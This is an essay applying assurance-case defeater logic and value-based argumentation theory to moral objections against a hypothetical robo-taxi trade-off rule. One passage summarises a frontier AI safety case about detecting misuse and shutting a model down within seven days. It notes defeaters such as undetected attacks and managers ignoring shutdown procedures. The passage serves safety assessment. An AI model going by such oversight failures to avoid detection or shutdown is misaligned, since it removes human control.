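Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, holds that a fact can be a reason in one situation and no reason in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. Dancy uses "disabler" for a fact that cancels a reason in this way and "attenuator" for one that only weakens it. Schroeder equates disablers with undercutting defeaters, and attenuators with partial undercutting defeaters.

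In the robo-taxi example, suppose injuries had fallen because people were afraid of the taxis and had stopped walking. The fall would then be no reason in favour of the rule. If fear explained only part of the fall, it would still be a reason, but a weaker one.

A resident who raises O2 can agree that eight fewer injuries a year is an excellent reason for the rule while denying that it is enough, so O2 is neither a disabler nor an attenuator. It counts as an undercutting defeater only because the operator's inference rule goes straight from that one reason to a verdict. Anyone who confuses undercutting with disabling will think the resident is dismissing the eight avoided injuries, and will find O2 much less reasonable than it is.

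Schroeder also doubts that undercutting defeaters always cancel a reason completely. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and scurry off, so you have good reason to believe he stole it. Then you learn that Tom has an identical twin. Contrary to what many philosophers have thought, some of your reason must survive this discovery, because you would have even weaker grounds for blaming Tom if there were a third identical sibling.

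Similarly, for O1, having few wheelchair users in the data weakens the forecast, and having none would weaken it further. Eliminative argumentation records a doubt only as removed or not removed, so the defeater type alone doesn't show how much O1 matters.

Joseph Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons for disregarding other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school, and has promised his wife to consider only the boy's interests. The high fees would normally count against the school, but the promise excludes them. Nair and Horty conclude that, on this interpretation, an exclusionary reason is "nothing but an undercutting defeater in the practical domain".

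Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, disagrees. A burger's tastiness is a reason to eat it. If someone has added something rotten, that undercuts the reason, because the burger is no longer tasty. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is just as tasty, but tastiness is not allowed to decide the kind of choice Kelly is making. Adams concludes that undercutting depends on the circumstances of a choice and exclusion on the choice itself. Similarly, an American court will disregard a confession that the police obtained illegally, even if nobody doubts that it is reliable.

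The rotten ingredient is an undermining defeater by the typing test, because the premise that the burger is tasty is now false. Fear of the taxis is a clearer case of undercutting, because injuries have still fallen but the fall no longer supports the rule. An exclusion is also undercutting by this test, since Kelly's burger is still tasty but its taste no longer supports eating it. Fear and exclusion need different answers, however. If the worry is that fear of the taxis caused the fall in injuries, the operator can show that people are walking as much as before. To answer an exclusion, the operator has to show that the choice is of a different kind, or that nothing disqualifies the reason from counting in that choice.

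The operator can also appeal to exclusion. Raz's account covers rules, such as one that requires a judge to impose a minimum sentence even when the facts favour leniency. If the city's licence required the operator to consider only the total number of injuries, the operator might reply that it was not entitled to weigh O3, just as the judge is not entitled to weigh the case for leniency. This reply would depend on the city's authority to give such an instruction, which the residents could also dispute.

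Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) comes closest to the engineers' own formula. A default is a rule of the form "if X, then usually Y", in which X is the reason. Anyone who has established X should accept Y, unless a stronger reason supports something incompatible with Y, or something removes X from consideration. Two defaults describe the dispute about the taxis:

- If a trade-off rule lowers the total number of serious injuries, it is usually acceptable.
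- If a trade-off rule puts extra risk on people who gain nothing from it, it is usually unacceptable.

Both defaults apply, and they conflict, so the outcome depends on which has priority. Horty's theory also lets people argue about the priorities and about whether to exclude a default. The engineers' formula puts all such arguments into one list of exceptions, which makes it harder to see how they affect each other.

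As Nair and Horty explain, Pollock holds that an undercutting defeater must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts, and Horty drops this condition. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael, who is less reliable than Eric, says that Eric is unreliable. Under Pollock's condition, Rachael's statement has no effect. Likewise, the operator could ignore a resident's doubts about the data simply because the engineers' forecast had more evidence behind it than the resident's word. Horty's view seems better for assurance cases, because a resident who knows that wheelchair users avoid the streets where the operator collected its data can have good reason to doubt the data without knowing anything else about injuries in the city.

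### Objections that fit badly

An engineer can find a type for each of the next four objections, but only by leaving part of the objection out.

Suppose the operator defends claim (b) group by group, arguing that no passenger, pedestrian or resident of the district could reasonably reject the rule. Delivery cyclists then point out that nobody considered them. Goodenough and colleagues give an almost exact parallel, using a small program made up of four blocks of instructions. They reason that if no block contains an error that makes every run fail, the program doesn't contain one either. The undercutting defeater is "Not all basic blocks have been identified", because a block that nobody listed could contain such an error. The cyclists' objection undercuts the operator's argument in the same way, since the cyclists may or may not have good grounds for rejecting the rule. The operator can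 add them to the list of groups and find out. Under claim (a), the cyclists would be in a worse position, because they could defeat the claim only if the list of requirements included one that concerned them.

Engineers can test a missing block of code once they find it, and the delay wrongs nobody. But cyclists may object to having had no say, even if the engineers correctly conclude without them that the taxis put them at no extra risk. Cyclists may also know of dangers that nobody else would think of. If so, leaving them off the list of groups also leaves those dangers off the list of defeaters. The operator could then remove every doubt on the list and report what Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, which means only that no identified doubt remains.

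Another resident might say that nobody can compare three minutes on every trip with one serious injury a year, because no number of minutes equals an injury. Nair and Horty discuss such cases through Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in the Second World War who felt bound to leave home and fight with the Free French, and equally bound to stay and look after his mother. His conflict differs from a tie, such as when you have promised dinner on the same night to each of two identical twins. A small advantage breaks a tie, so if one twin were leaving town tomorrow, you would have dinner with that one, whereas a slightly faster route to the Free French would not have settled the student's choice.

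The strongest argument for classifying this objection as an undercutting defeater is that the operator's argument against the speed cap assumes that the delay outweighs the injury, and its conclusion does not follow if nobody can compare the two. Prakken's system can also represent the resulting position. When two arguments rebut each other and neither is stronger, each defeats the other, and without further arguments both are "defensible" and neither is "justified".

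However, the system gives the same result when two reasons are equally strong, so the record would not show whether a small improvement on one side could settle the matter. The typing test also assumes that the claim is either true or false. If the goods are incomparable, there may be no fact about which rule is right all things considered, though Sartre's student may still have been permitted either to go or to stay. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the operator has chosen the right rule more than the claim that the rule is one of several acceptable ones.

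A third resident objects to pricing injuries at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the taxis make a million trips a year. The speed cap would then add 50,000 hours of travel a year. The operator values an hour at £20, so the delay costs £1 million a year, and it rejects the cap because it values one serious injury at less than that. The resident would object just as much to a price of £2 million, even though that price would reverse the decision.

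Adams's account of exclusion fits this objection well. The resident can accept that the passengers' convenience is a real benefit and still deny that it may count in a decision about serious injuries to other people. The engineer would record an undercutting defeater because the arithmetic is correct but the conclusion does not follow from it. Since exclusion depends on the kind of choice, the operator could still count minutes when choosing between two equally safe routes. The operator might reply that any taxi travelling faster than walking pace trades some risk of injury for time, so nobody could meet the resident's standard. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such trade-offs are always wrong, but it is weaker against a resident who accepts some risk from traffic and doubts only that saving passengers three minutes can justify this much risk.

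Calling the objection an undercutting defeater still misses part of it, because the label suggests that the operator could answer it with a better argument from the same figures, whereas the resident wants the operator to stop using those figures. Calling it a rebutting defeater would be worse, because the operator might then weigh it against the £1 million as one more cost.

O4, the objection that the operator had no right to decide this for the residents, fits the three types worst, although it can be classified in several ways. If the case includes a premise stating which body has authority over the trade-off rule, O4 undermines that premise. Under claim (b), O4 is a rebutting defeater if people may reasonably reject a decision because of who made it. O4 can also work by exclusion, since even excellent reasons may not count when the choice belongs to someone else, as when a neighbour is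 right that your garden wall should come down but has no right to knock it down.

Bagnoli gives an example of such a dispute. You have promised to return a book to the person who lent it to you, then discover that it belongs to somebody else. You and the lender may now disagree about whether the promise binds you at all, which is a separate question from how much weight a promise has. The residents likewise dispute whether the operator's decision binds them, and could do so without disputing how the operator weighed injuries against time.

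Whichever type the engineer chooses, the operator writes the case, so the operator words O4, classifies it and judges whether the evidence has removed it. But O4 is a complaint about the operator deciding things on the residents' behalf. If the operator considers O4 and dismisses it, the residents have the same complaint again. An independent assessor would help only if the residents accepted the assessor's right to judge. No argument about injuries can answer O4. An answer would have to come from people who have the right to decide, for example through a vote or a regulator's mandate, and they might well choose the same trade-off rule.

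## What it takes to eliminate a moral objection

The operator can tell from an objection's type what kind of answer would be relevant, but not when an answer is good enough. Under the engineers' standard, given in Goodenough and colleagues' glossary, eliminating a defeater means giving an argument that shows it to be false. It is not enough to show that the defeater is unlikely or that something else matters more.

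Some defeaters turn out to be true. Goodenough and colleagues consider a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures, although its makers claim it is reliable. They say the makers can only fix the system or change the claim so that the failure is irrelevant, for instance by claiming reliability only above freezing and telling people not to use the system below it. Changing the claim removes the doubt that the failure cast on the old claim, but the system still fails in the cold. Engineers can usually ignore this difference between the two responses, provided that users heed the warning. It matters more for moral objections, because the person objecting may care a great deal about the failure and not at all about the claim.

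### Refuted, sustained, addressed or accepted

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of its defeaters have been eliminated. In their example of a small program, they list eight defeaters for one claim and eliminate four, which gives a score of 4/8. They do not simplify this to 1/2, because that would suggest that there were only two doubts to begin with. An operator who had eliminated O1 and O2, but not O3 or O4, would score 2/4. The operator could then reach 98/100 by adding 96 objections that nobody holds and refuting them all. *Defeater Cards* warns that "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of assurance cases.

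*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method that gives no partial credit. A case succeeds only if its developers have dealt with every doubt they know of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and colleagues later added a logic in which each claim is true, false or unsupported. A proven defeater normally leaves the claim unsupported, as an open one does, because it may cast doubt on the claim without showing that the claim is false. Anyone who finds an unsupported claim therefore has to look at the defeater to see whether the engineers should keep investigating or start making changes.

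| State of the defeater | What it means | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has settled whether it is true | Unsupported |
| Refuted | An argument shows that it is false | As if nobody had raised it |
| Sustained | An argument shows that it is true | Unsupported until the system or the case changes |
| Addressed | Usually, a change means that it no longer applies | As if nobody had raised it, though it can stay in the case as a comment |
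| Accepted as a residual doubt | It may be true, but the risk is insignificant | As if nobody had raised it |

The last row is a problem for moral objections. This logic assigns the value "false" to a defeater that the engineers accept as a residual doubt, just as it does to one they have refuted. That is harmless when the doubt is, say, that a system built to withstand two faults could suffer a third, which is possible but very unlikely. If the operator treated O3 in the same way, it could concede that the rule puts an unfair risk on the district, accept that, and still finish with the same supported top claim as an operator who had shown O3 to be false. Someone reading only the top claim could not tell whether the operator had eliminated the objection or overruled it.

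*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires developers to address every doubt, but they can do this by knowingly accepting a doubt instead of eliminating it. Developers who find a full refutation tedious may also leave it unfinished, explain why they are satisfied and mark the defeater as addressed. This saves time when the doubt is about a software test, but with O3 it would make the standard the satisfaction of the operator, the party the residents are complaining about.

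*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies these rules to a hypothetical case about an advanced AI model that criminals might use for cyberattacks. Part of the argument is that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detecting the attack would take one day, revising the safety case five, and shutting down the model one. One defeater is that new types of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep a system running have ignored shutdown procedures. While either defeater is open, the seven-day claim is unsupported, and so is the top claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

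The paper also describes what the developer might change if each defeater proved true. To address slow detection, it could make the model less capable of new types of attack and then collect fresh evidence. To address the ignored shutdown procedure, it could have an independent authority oversee the decision. This second change alters who controls the model without altering the model itself, which is roughly what the residents who raise O4 are asking for.

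None of these engineers discusses moral objections, so the judgements below about which replies eliminate one are inferences from their definitions.

### Facts, principles and missing premises

O1, the objection that the forecast rests on data with few wheelchair users, is the easiest to eliminate. The data may include many wheelchair users under another heading, in which case the resident who raised O1 is mistaken. If the resident is right, the operator can collect better data and rerun the forecast. In that case O1 is sustained and then addressed, and it no longer applies to the forecast the case relies on. Either way the operator has eliminated O1, but the record should show which happened, since in the second case a resident found a real flaw.

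*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves open whether eliminating a defeater increases confidence or only restores the confidence the engineers had before someone raised it. For O1, the new data would justify more confidence than the operator was entitled to at the start, though possibly no more than the operator already had.

Facts can also eliminate O3, the objection that the rule puts extra risk on people who gain nothing from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that district residents used to suffer 3 of the 18 serious injuries a year in the rest of the city and now suffer 1 of the 9, while injuries inside the district have risen from 2 to 3. If everyone injured inside the district lives there, the residents' total has fallen from 5 to 4. They gain as a group, so O3 is false as stated. But someone too old or too young to leave the district unaccompanied faces only the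 increase inside it. If such a person objects, the lower total doesn't resolve the objection, and the operator still has a narrower version of O3 to address.

The operator might instead accept the facts and argue that the moral principle does not apply. Ambulances drive fast through streets where nobody has called one, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the people who live there. So perhaps it isn't always wrong to put extra risk on people who gain nothing. The residents have a good reply. Anyone may need an ambulance, so people do gain from having them on the road, whereas nobody in the district can use a taxi. The operator would have a stronger argument if the residents had voted for the service after seeing the forecast, because the principle concerns risks that one party puts on another, and the residents would have chosen this risk themselves.

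A successful argument of this kind would eliminate O3 as thoroughly as a new measurement would, but it is hard to know whether the argument has succeeded. Bloomfield and colleagues offer some help. They allow an engineer to attack a defeater with a second defeater, but warn that the second achieves nothing if it merely denies the first, and should normally attack something specific in the argument for it. By this standard, "we do not think the rule is wrong" does not answer O3. The ambulance argument is at least a proper attempt, because it attacks the principle on which O3 depends.

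If the parties still disagree, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that each develop its own argument about the defeater, and they expect the investigation to eventually settle whether the defeater is true. Moral disputes often do not end that way. When a dispute stays unresolved, the operator does not win by default, because the claim is still unsupported.

Eliminating O2, the objection that a lower total does not show that the distribution is acceptable, requires a repair to the inference. Bloomfield and colleagues give a simple example of such a repair. An electrician who has fitted a light argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. Somebody objects that working now is not enough, since any of the three may soon fail. The objection is fair, so the electrician adds an argument about the future and marks the objection as addressed. Bloomfield and Rushby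 treat missing assumptions as a special case of defeat that is fairly easy to manage, because the engineers add to the argument without having to rewrite it.

The operator could add the premise that no group's risk rises. Its inference rule would then be "If the total falls and no group's risk rises, then (usually) the rule is acceptable." This is a much better inference, and it eliminates O2, but on the original figures the new premise is false, because injuries in the district rise from 2 to 3. The operator has moved the problem from the inference to a premise, where everyone can see it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making each step of an argument as close to a strict deduction as possible, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide".

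Repairing an inference can eliminate the objection that prompted the repair and still leave the argument open to others. With the speed cap, the premise would be true of the district as a whole, but it might still be false of the wheelchair users there, if injuries to them rose while injuries to their neighbours fell. The operator would also have to defend its list of groups, and to answer anyone who thought that a rule that halves injuries in the rest of the city should benefit the district too.

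### Changing the system or narrowing the claim

The speed cap is also the most convincing reply to O3. With the cap, the rule no longer puts extra risk on the residents, so the factual premise of O3 is false. The residents don't have to change their moral views, and nobody has to decide whether those views are correct.

In the terms of Assurance 2.0, O3 is sustained and then addressed. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping such a defeater in the case as documentation, with a note of the original problem and how the engineers solved it, because future reviewers may have the same doubt. The taxi operator should also keep O3 because it might raise the speed limit again to attract passengers, which would make the objection true again. The operator should therefore list "the speed cap is in force" among the defeater's underlying assumptions, so that reviewers know to reassess O3 if that changes.

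Redesign works only from the day the cap takes effect, so if the taxis have already run for two years without it, the objection to those two years stands. Passengers may also object to the longer trips. And the cap does not eliminate O4, because the operator would be imposing it on the residents just as it imposed the original rule.

If the operator will not change how the taxis drive, it can narrow its claim. It does this honestly, and not only in words, if it takes the service out of the district and claims that the trade-off rule is acceptable in the rest of the city. Injuries in the district then return to 2, and if the detours cause no injuries elsewhere, the city's total is 11, the same as with the speed cap. This eliminates O3 and, like the advice not to use a system below freezing, changes the claim and the use of the system together.

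The operator could also leave the taxis where they are and claim only that the rule is acceptable to passengers. O3 would then be irrelevant to the claim, since the people who raised it are not passengers. The case might contain no open defeaters, even though injuries in the district would still be 3 a year.

It is hard to fault this by the engineers' definition alone, because Goodenough and colleagues explicitly allow people to change a claim until a failure becomes irrelevant. The fault appears when someone tries to use the case. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that assurance cases generally have a single purpose, to support a decision about whether a system may be deployed. The claim about the rest of the city supports a decision to run taxis there, but the claim about passengers does not support running them through a district full of people who aren't passengers. If the operator deploys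 the taxis in that district anyway, O3 remains an objection to the deployment, even though the case no longer covers it.

The same check applies to subtler changes, such as replacing claim (b), that nobody could reasonably reject the decision, with claim (a), that the system meets a list of requirements. The operator may make the weaker claim, but it may not keep deploying the taxis as though it had established the stronger one.

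### When the objector gives up

A defeater is a statement, so a moral objection to the taxis does not become false just because the person who raised it later drops it.

Suppose a resident who raised O3 sees the figures showing that the residents' own injuries have fallen from 5 to 4, and says, "I was wrong, we do benefit." The figures eliminate the objection, because they show that O3 is false whether or not the resident accepts them. The resident's change of mind is fairly good evidence that the figures are convincing, since this person knows the district and had no wish to be convinced.

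Another resident goes to four evening meetings, sees the same slides each time, and stops coming. A third rents a flat from a landlord who has a contract to park the fleet, and decides it is wiser to say nothing more. The operator's log might show three withdrawals, but the second and third are not evidence about whether O3 is true. If anything, they are a reason to check whether other people have also kept quiet.

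To tell these cases apart, the operator can ask what changed the person's mind and write down the answer. *Defeater Cards* considers a written justification especially important when somebody dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning. If the justification is "The resident accepts the new injury figures", a reviewer can check the figures, but "The resident no longer attends" contains no reasoning to check. The operator can also imagine a neighbour raising the same objection the next day. If the operator could give the neighbour a good answer, it has eliminated the objection. Otherwise the objection still stands, even though one person has stopped raising it.

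Objections about consent, such as O4, are an exception, because a change of mind can change the facts they rest on. If the residents later authorise the rule, with full information and a real chance to refuse, the operator is no longer deciding for them. This can eliminate the objection, at least for the future. The authorisation must come from the residents collectively or from someone entitled to speak for them, because one resident can't consent on behalf of the other 49,999.

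### Does outweighing an objection eliminate it?

The operator may prefer a simpler reply to O3. It could argue that, compared with having no service, its rule prevents nine serious injuries a year in the rest of the city and causes one more in the district, and that nine outweighs one. The operator would then accept everything the residents have said about the extra risk, but claim that preventing the nine injuries matters more. Whether this reply eliminates O3 depends on what "wrong" means in O3. Someone who says it is wrong to put extra risk on the district may mean that the rule is impermissible, so the operator must not use it, or that the rule wrongs the people who live there.

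"This rule is impermissible" is a judgment about all the reasons for and against the rule. If the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, that judgment is normally false, and an argument that shows this eliminates the objection by the engineers' definition. But if a resident believes that some acts are forbidden however much good they do, the operator would have to argue against that principle before weighing the reasons.

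Suppose the operator words claim (d) as "the rule is permissible, all things considered". The objection that the rule is impermissible is then the claim's negation, which Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater. If the defeater is true, the claim is false, and refuting the defeater establishes the claim. This wording is therefore ideal for an operator that wants a definite result.

The speed cap would remove the extra injury in the district while preserving the whole benefit to the rest of the city. The nine avoided injuries cannot outweigh the extra one, because the operator could avoid those nine without adding the one in the district. The operator must instead weigh the extra injury against the three minutes that the cap would add to each trip. Citing the nine avoided injuries may refute the objection that it is impermissible to run the service at all, but it does not refute the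 objection that it is impermissible to run it without the cap.

Dealing with objections one at a time can also be misleading. If engineers refute every possible reason why a system might be unsafe, nothing remains to make it unsafe. But a moral objection that is outweighed still counts, and several can add up. Suppose the benefits of the rule have a weight of 10, while the unfair risk and the district's loss of quiet streets where children can play each have a weight of 6. The benefits outweigh either objection alone, but the two together come to 12. An operator that used the same benefits to dismiss each objection separately would wrongly conclude that the rule was permissible.

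"This rule wrongs us", by contrast, concerns what the operator is doing to the people of the district, so injuries avoided elsewhere do not make it false. The residents still bear the extra risk, gain nothing and had no choice. To refute it, the operator would have to use one of the earlier replies, such as showing that the residents do gain. Outweighing defeats only the linking premise, that a rule which wrongs people in this way cannot be acceptable.

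To eliminate a defeater, Goodenough and colleagues require someone to show that it is false, but "this rule wrongs us" may be true. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept an analysis showing that a supposed defeater is not one, so even a true statement can be eliminated if it has no bearing on the claim. In safety engineering the two standards nearly always give the same result, since nobody minds setting aside a fact that has no bearing on safety. In an ethical case, the looser standard would let the operator eliminate a true complaint by pointing out that claim (d) is compatible with it.

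Many people would say that you wrong a friend if you break a promise to them, even for a good enough reason, and that the friend's complaint is therefore not a mistake. On this view, the district's complaint can also be true while the rule is permissible, so showing that the rule is permissible does not eliminate the complaint. Whether the operator would then owe the district compensation or an apology is a separate matter. If acts that are right on balance never wronged anyone, the two wordings would amount to the same thing, and outweighing would refute both. This may hold in some cases. For example, a fire crew that floods a cellar to save a street harms the cellar's owner, but perhaps does not wrong them.

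There are good reasons to record O3 as "impermissible". The case exists to support a decision about whether the operator may use the rule. A resident who wants the taxis stopped is making this stronger claim and deserves an answer to it. The weaker wording would also be impractical, because almost any road scheme leaves somebody worse off. If each true complaint of being wronged counted as an open defeater of the top claim, hardly any such claim could be supported.

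There are equally good reasons to record the objection as "wrongs us". To defend "impermissible", the residents would need a view about injuries, journey times and alternatives across the whole city, and the operator has most of the data. The residents are much better placed to say what the rule does to them. The weaker wording also keeps the speed cap under consideration. Once the operator has refuted "impermissible", the case contains no reason to look for a better rule, whereas "wrongs us" remains such a reason for as long as it is true.

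The operator can avoid choosing between "impermissible" and "wrongs us" by recording them as separate defeaters, since they need different answers. It could then refute "impermissible" by weighing, if the weighing is sound, and leave "wrongs us" unrefuted. It would also have to decide which claim "wrongs us" affects. Bloomfield and colleagues leave that decision to human judgement and assume in their logic that a defeater matters to whatever it points at. If a true "wrongs us" were directed at the claim that the rule is permissible, that claim would be unsupported. If it were directed at a separate claim that the rule wrongs nobody, it would show that claim to be false, and the rule's permissibility would still have to be argued on its own merits.

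The people who raised O3 should decide what they meant by it, and the operator can ask them, "If we proved that this rule does more good than any alternative, would you say you had been mistaken?" A resident who says yes was calling the rule impermissible. One who says "No, you would still be doing it to us" was making a complaint that no amount of good elsewhere can disprove.

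## Overruling an objection by ranking values

The operator may have no refutation left when a resident replies "you would still be doing it to us", and may keep the rule anyway. It then overrules the objection, but eliminative argumentation has no way to mark an objection as overruled. Argumentation theorists can represent overruling by drawing the arguments as a graph and ranking the values behind them.

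### In, out and undecided

Phan Minh Dung introduced these graphs in 1995. Each point is an argument, and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. What the arguments say plays no part. Bloomfield and Rushby, who considered the theory for assurance cases, give the usual rules for labelling the points:

- An argument is *in* (accepted) if every argument that attacks it is out, or if nothing attacks it.
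- An argument is *out* (rejected) if at least one argument that attacks it is in.
- Any other argument is *undecided*.

Suppose that O1, the objection about wheelchair users, attacks the operator's forecast, and that an audit showing plenty of wheelchair users in the data attacks O1. Nothing attacks the audit, so it is in. O1 is therefore out, and the forecast is in again.

The rules allow more than one answer when two arguments attack each other. In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) gives the example of Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. Either argument can be in and the other out, or both can be undecided, and nothing in the graph favours one of these labellings.

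Argumentation theorists call an argument "overruled" when an accepted argument defeats it. Here the word means nearly the opposite, because an overruled objection still stands.

### Attacks that fail for some audiences

Bench-Capon argues in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that such graphs are too abstract for moral and legal disputes. For example, one person might want to raise income tax to promote equality, while another opposes the increase because they think enterprise deserves its reward. Each may grant that the other has a point, but neither is likely to withdraw, because they disagree about which value matters more.

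Bench-Capon therefore attaches a value to each argument and gives each audience a ranking of the values. An attack then succeeds or fails by this rule:

*A defeats B if A attacks B, unless the audience ranks B's value above A's.*

Failed attacks drop out of the graph, and the labels depend on the attacks that remain. An attack always succeeds if the two arguments share a value or if the audience has not ranked the arguments' values.

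An argument is "objectively acceptable" if it is accepted under every ranking of the values, "subjectively acceptable" if it is accepted under some rankings, and "indefensible" if it is accepted under none.

Bench-Capon's main example shows that an argument can win under every ranking even when people disagree about values. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before collapsing into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out, and uses some of hers. An audience that ranks property above life has to conclude that Hal must replace the insulin. An audience that ranks life above property has to conclude the same, even if Hal is too poor to replace it. The argument that nobody should die of poverty would excuse him, but it loses to another argument about life, that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's, as Hal did when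 he used Carla's insulin.

Bench-Capon lets a factual argument defeat any other, however the audience ranks its values. In a variant of the example, Carla is a pharmacist who needs no insulin herself, and somebody objects that other diabetics may depend on her stock. The reply that she has plenty is a factual argument, but another argument can still attack it, such as the argument that Hal could not have known how much she had.

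### The same objection overruled and eliminated

Two arguments are enough to start analysing the robo-taxi dispute. P is the operator's argument that the rule is acceptable because it lowers serious injuries in the city from 20 a year to 12. Its value is total safety. O3 attacks P and is the residents' objection that the risk is unfair. Its value is fairness.

If the audience ranks fairness above total safety, O3's attack on P succeeds, so the audience accepts O3 and rejects P. If it ranks total safety higher, the attack fails and the audience accepts P, the operator's argument. It still accepts O3, because nothing attacks O3, and overruling an objection means accepting both the objection and the argument it was raised against. The operator also has to take a position on the values, because the attack succeeds for an audience that has no ranking.

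Now suppose the operator introduces the speed cap. A new factual argument is that injuries in the district are back to 2 a year, so the rule puts no extra risk on the residents. This argument attacks O3 and succeeds for every audience. O3 is out and P is in, however anyone ranks fairness and safety, so the operator has eliminated the objection. If speed records later showed that the taxis were ignoring the cap, those records would defeat the new argument. O3 would be in again, and whether P is in would again depend on the ranking.

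This contrast depends on drawing only one arrow, from O3 to P. One could equally treat P and O3 as attacking each other, since P concludes that the rule is acceptable and O3 concludes that it is not. With arrows in both directions, the ranking decides which attack succeeds, and the defeated argument is out.

| Graph | Total safety ranked higher | Fairness ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| O3 attacks P | P in, O3 in | P out, O3 in |
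| O3 attacks P, and the speed cap attacks O3 | P in, O3 out | P in, O3 out |
| P and O3 attack each other | P in, O3 out | P out, O3 in |

An operator can therefore report O3 as out by ranking total safety higher and drawing two arrows, without changing anything on the road. P and O3 get the same labels as they would if the operator had introduced the cap.

Reviewers can detect the difference by ranking fairness higher, which brings O3 back in only if there is no cap. The check is useful but not perfect, because an argument can be out under every ranking for different reasons. For example, Hal's defence is that people may use another's property to save their own lives. Those who put life first reject it because Hal endangered Carla, and those who put property first reject it because he owes her compensation. An operator that finds an objection out under every ranking should still record which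 argument defeated it under each one.

### One arrow or two?

Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, would object to the single arrow. In their view, an attack shows that two arguments contain incompatible information. A ranking cannot make them compatible and only settles which argument someone may use against the other. They conclude that nobody should accept two arguments when one attacks the other, even if the attack fails, so on this view the label "P in, O3 in" is a mistake.

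Whether they are right about O3 depends on what the residents mean by "wrong". If O3 means that the rule is impermissible, it contradicts P, so no audience can consistently accept both, and two arrows represent the conflict better. If O3 means that the rule wrongs the residents, an audience can consistently accept it along with P, much as a supporter of higher taxes can accept that enterprise deserves its reward. This is an inference from the two accounts, neither of which discusses complaints of being wronged. It suggests that the operator should ask the residents which meaning they intended before drawing the graph.

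Even when everyone agrees on the arrows and the ranking, the labels depend on how the theory treats a failed attack. Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) compare four common methods in *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*. If O3 attacks P, P does not attack O3, and the audience ranks total safety higher, each method gives a different result.

| What the method does with an attack on a higher-ranked argument | Effect here | Labels |
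|---|---|---|
| Removes it | No attack remains | P in, O3 in |
| Reverses it | P attacks O3 | P in, O3 out |
| Removes it only if the target attacks back | O3 still attacks P | P out, O3 in |
| Reverses it, and also keeps the original if the target does not attack back | P and O3 attack each other | Either one in, or both undecided |

Removal is the most common method, according to *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022), and Bench-Capon's rule implies it. It is also the only one of the four that shows O3 as overruled. Reversal makes an overruled objection look eliminated. The method that removes an attack only when it is mutual restricts the operator most. Zaninotto and colleagues prove that under this method no ranking can produce labels that the original graph did not already allow, so a ranking can break a tie between P and O3 but cannot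 make P acceptable against an unanswered objection.

An assurance case that reports "in" and "out" should therefore name the method it used. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether O3 is out because of something the operator did or because of a convention in the software.

### Why "rebutting" is a label that permits overruling

The graphs so far ignore how one argument attacks another. ASPIC+, the framework that Modgil and Prakken develop, builds each argument out of premises and inference rules, so it can distinguish the three types of attack. It also separates an attack, which is a conflict between arguments, from a defeat, which is an attack that succeeds. A defeats B in either of two cases:

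- A undercuts B.
- A rebuts or undermines B, and A is not weaker than the part of B that it attacks.

Strength matters for rebutting attacks because there are reasons for and against the same conclusion, and people need some ranking to choose between them, such as a ranking of legal rules, of values or of sources by reliability. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutting attack is different because it already contains a preference for not drawing the inference. A ranking that blocked the attack would contradict that preference. Under Pollock's red lamp, for example, it makes no difference how highly you rank the rule that things are usually the colour they look.

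Whether an undermining attack succeeds normally depends on strength too, except when the premise merely assumes that there is no evidence to the contrary. Such evidence defeats the premise whatever the ranking, because the argument relied on its absence.

For the operator, these rules make some objections much easier to set aside than others:

- O1 undermines the forecast. The operator can resist it by showing that the forecast has better support than the objection. It cannot do so if its premise was only "we know of no gaps in the data", because O1 names one.
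- O2 undercuts the step from a lower total to an acceptable rule. No ranking of values blocks it, so the operator has to argue against O2 or repair the step.
- O3 rebuts the claim. An operator that ranks total safety above fairness can let the attack fail and leave O3 unanswered.

Classifying an objection as rebutting therefore allows it to be overruled. The residents could avoid this by stating O3 in its undercutting form, that a lower total for the city does not justify extra risk for people who gain nothing. The same complaint would then succeed against P however the values were ranked.

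The operator can still defend the rule after the residents reword their objection as an undercutting attack. If it could not, every objector would reword and no decision would survive. An undercutting attack does not show that the rule is wrong, so the operator may offer another argument for it, or may answer the attack directly by arguing that eight fewer injuries a year do justify one more in the district. Modgil and Prakken allow such a direct reply to depend on preferences, so the ranking of values returns one step later. The residents still gain from the rewording, because the operator has to make an argument it could otherwise have left out.

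ASPIC+ also limits what a ranking can protect, because it compares an objection's strength with that of the part of the argument it attacks. Suppose the operator guesses that nobody in the district minds the taxis, infers that the rule is fair to residents, and then applies a well-established principle that a fair rule with a lower total is acceptable. A survey shows that many residents do mind. If the operator judged its whole argument by the strength of that last principle, the survey might be too weak to defeat it, and the operator could keep its conclusion even though the survey had refuted its initial guess. Prakken shows that methods that ignore the structure of arguments permit this kind of result. ASPIC+ compares the survey with the guess, and if the guess is defeated, so is every argument that depends on it.

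### The engineers' case against argumentation theory

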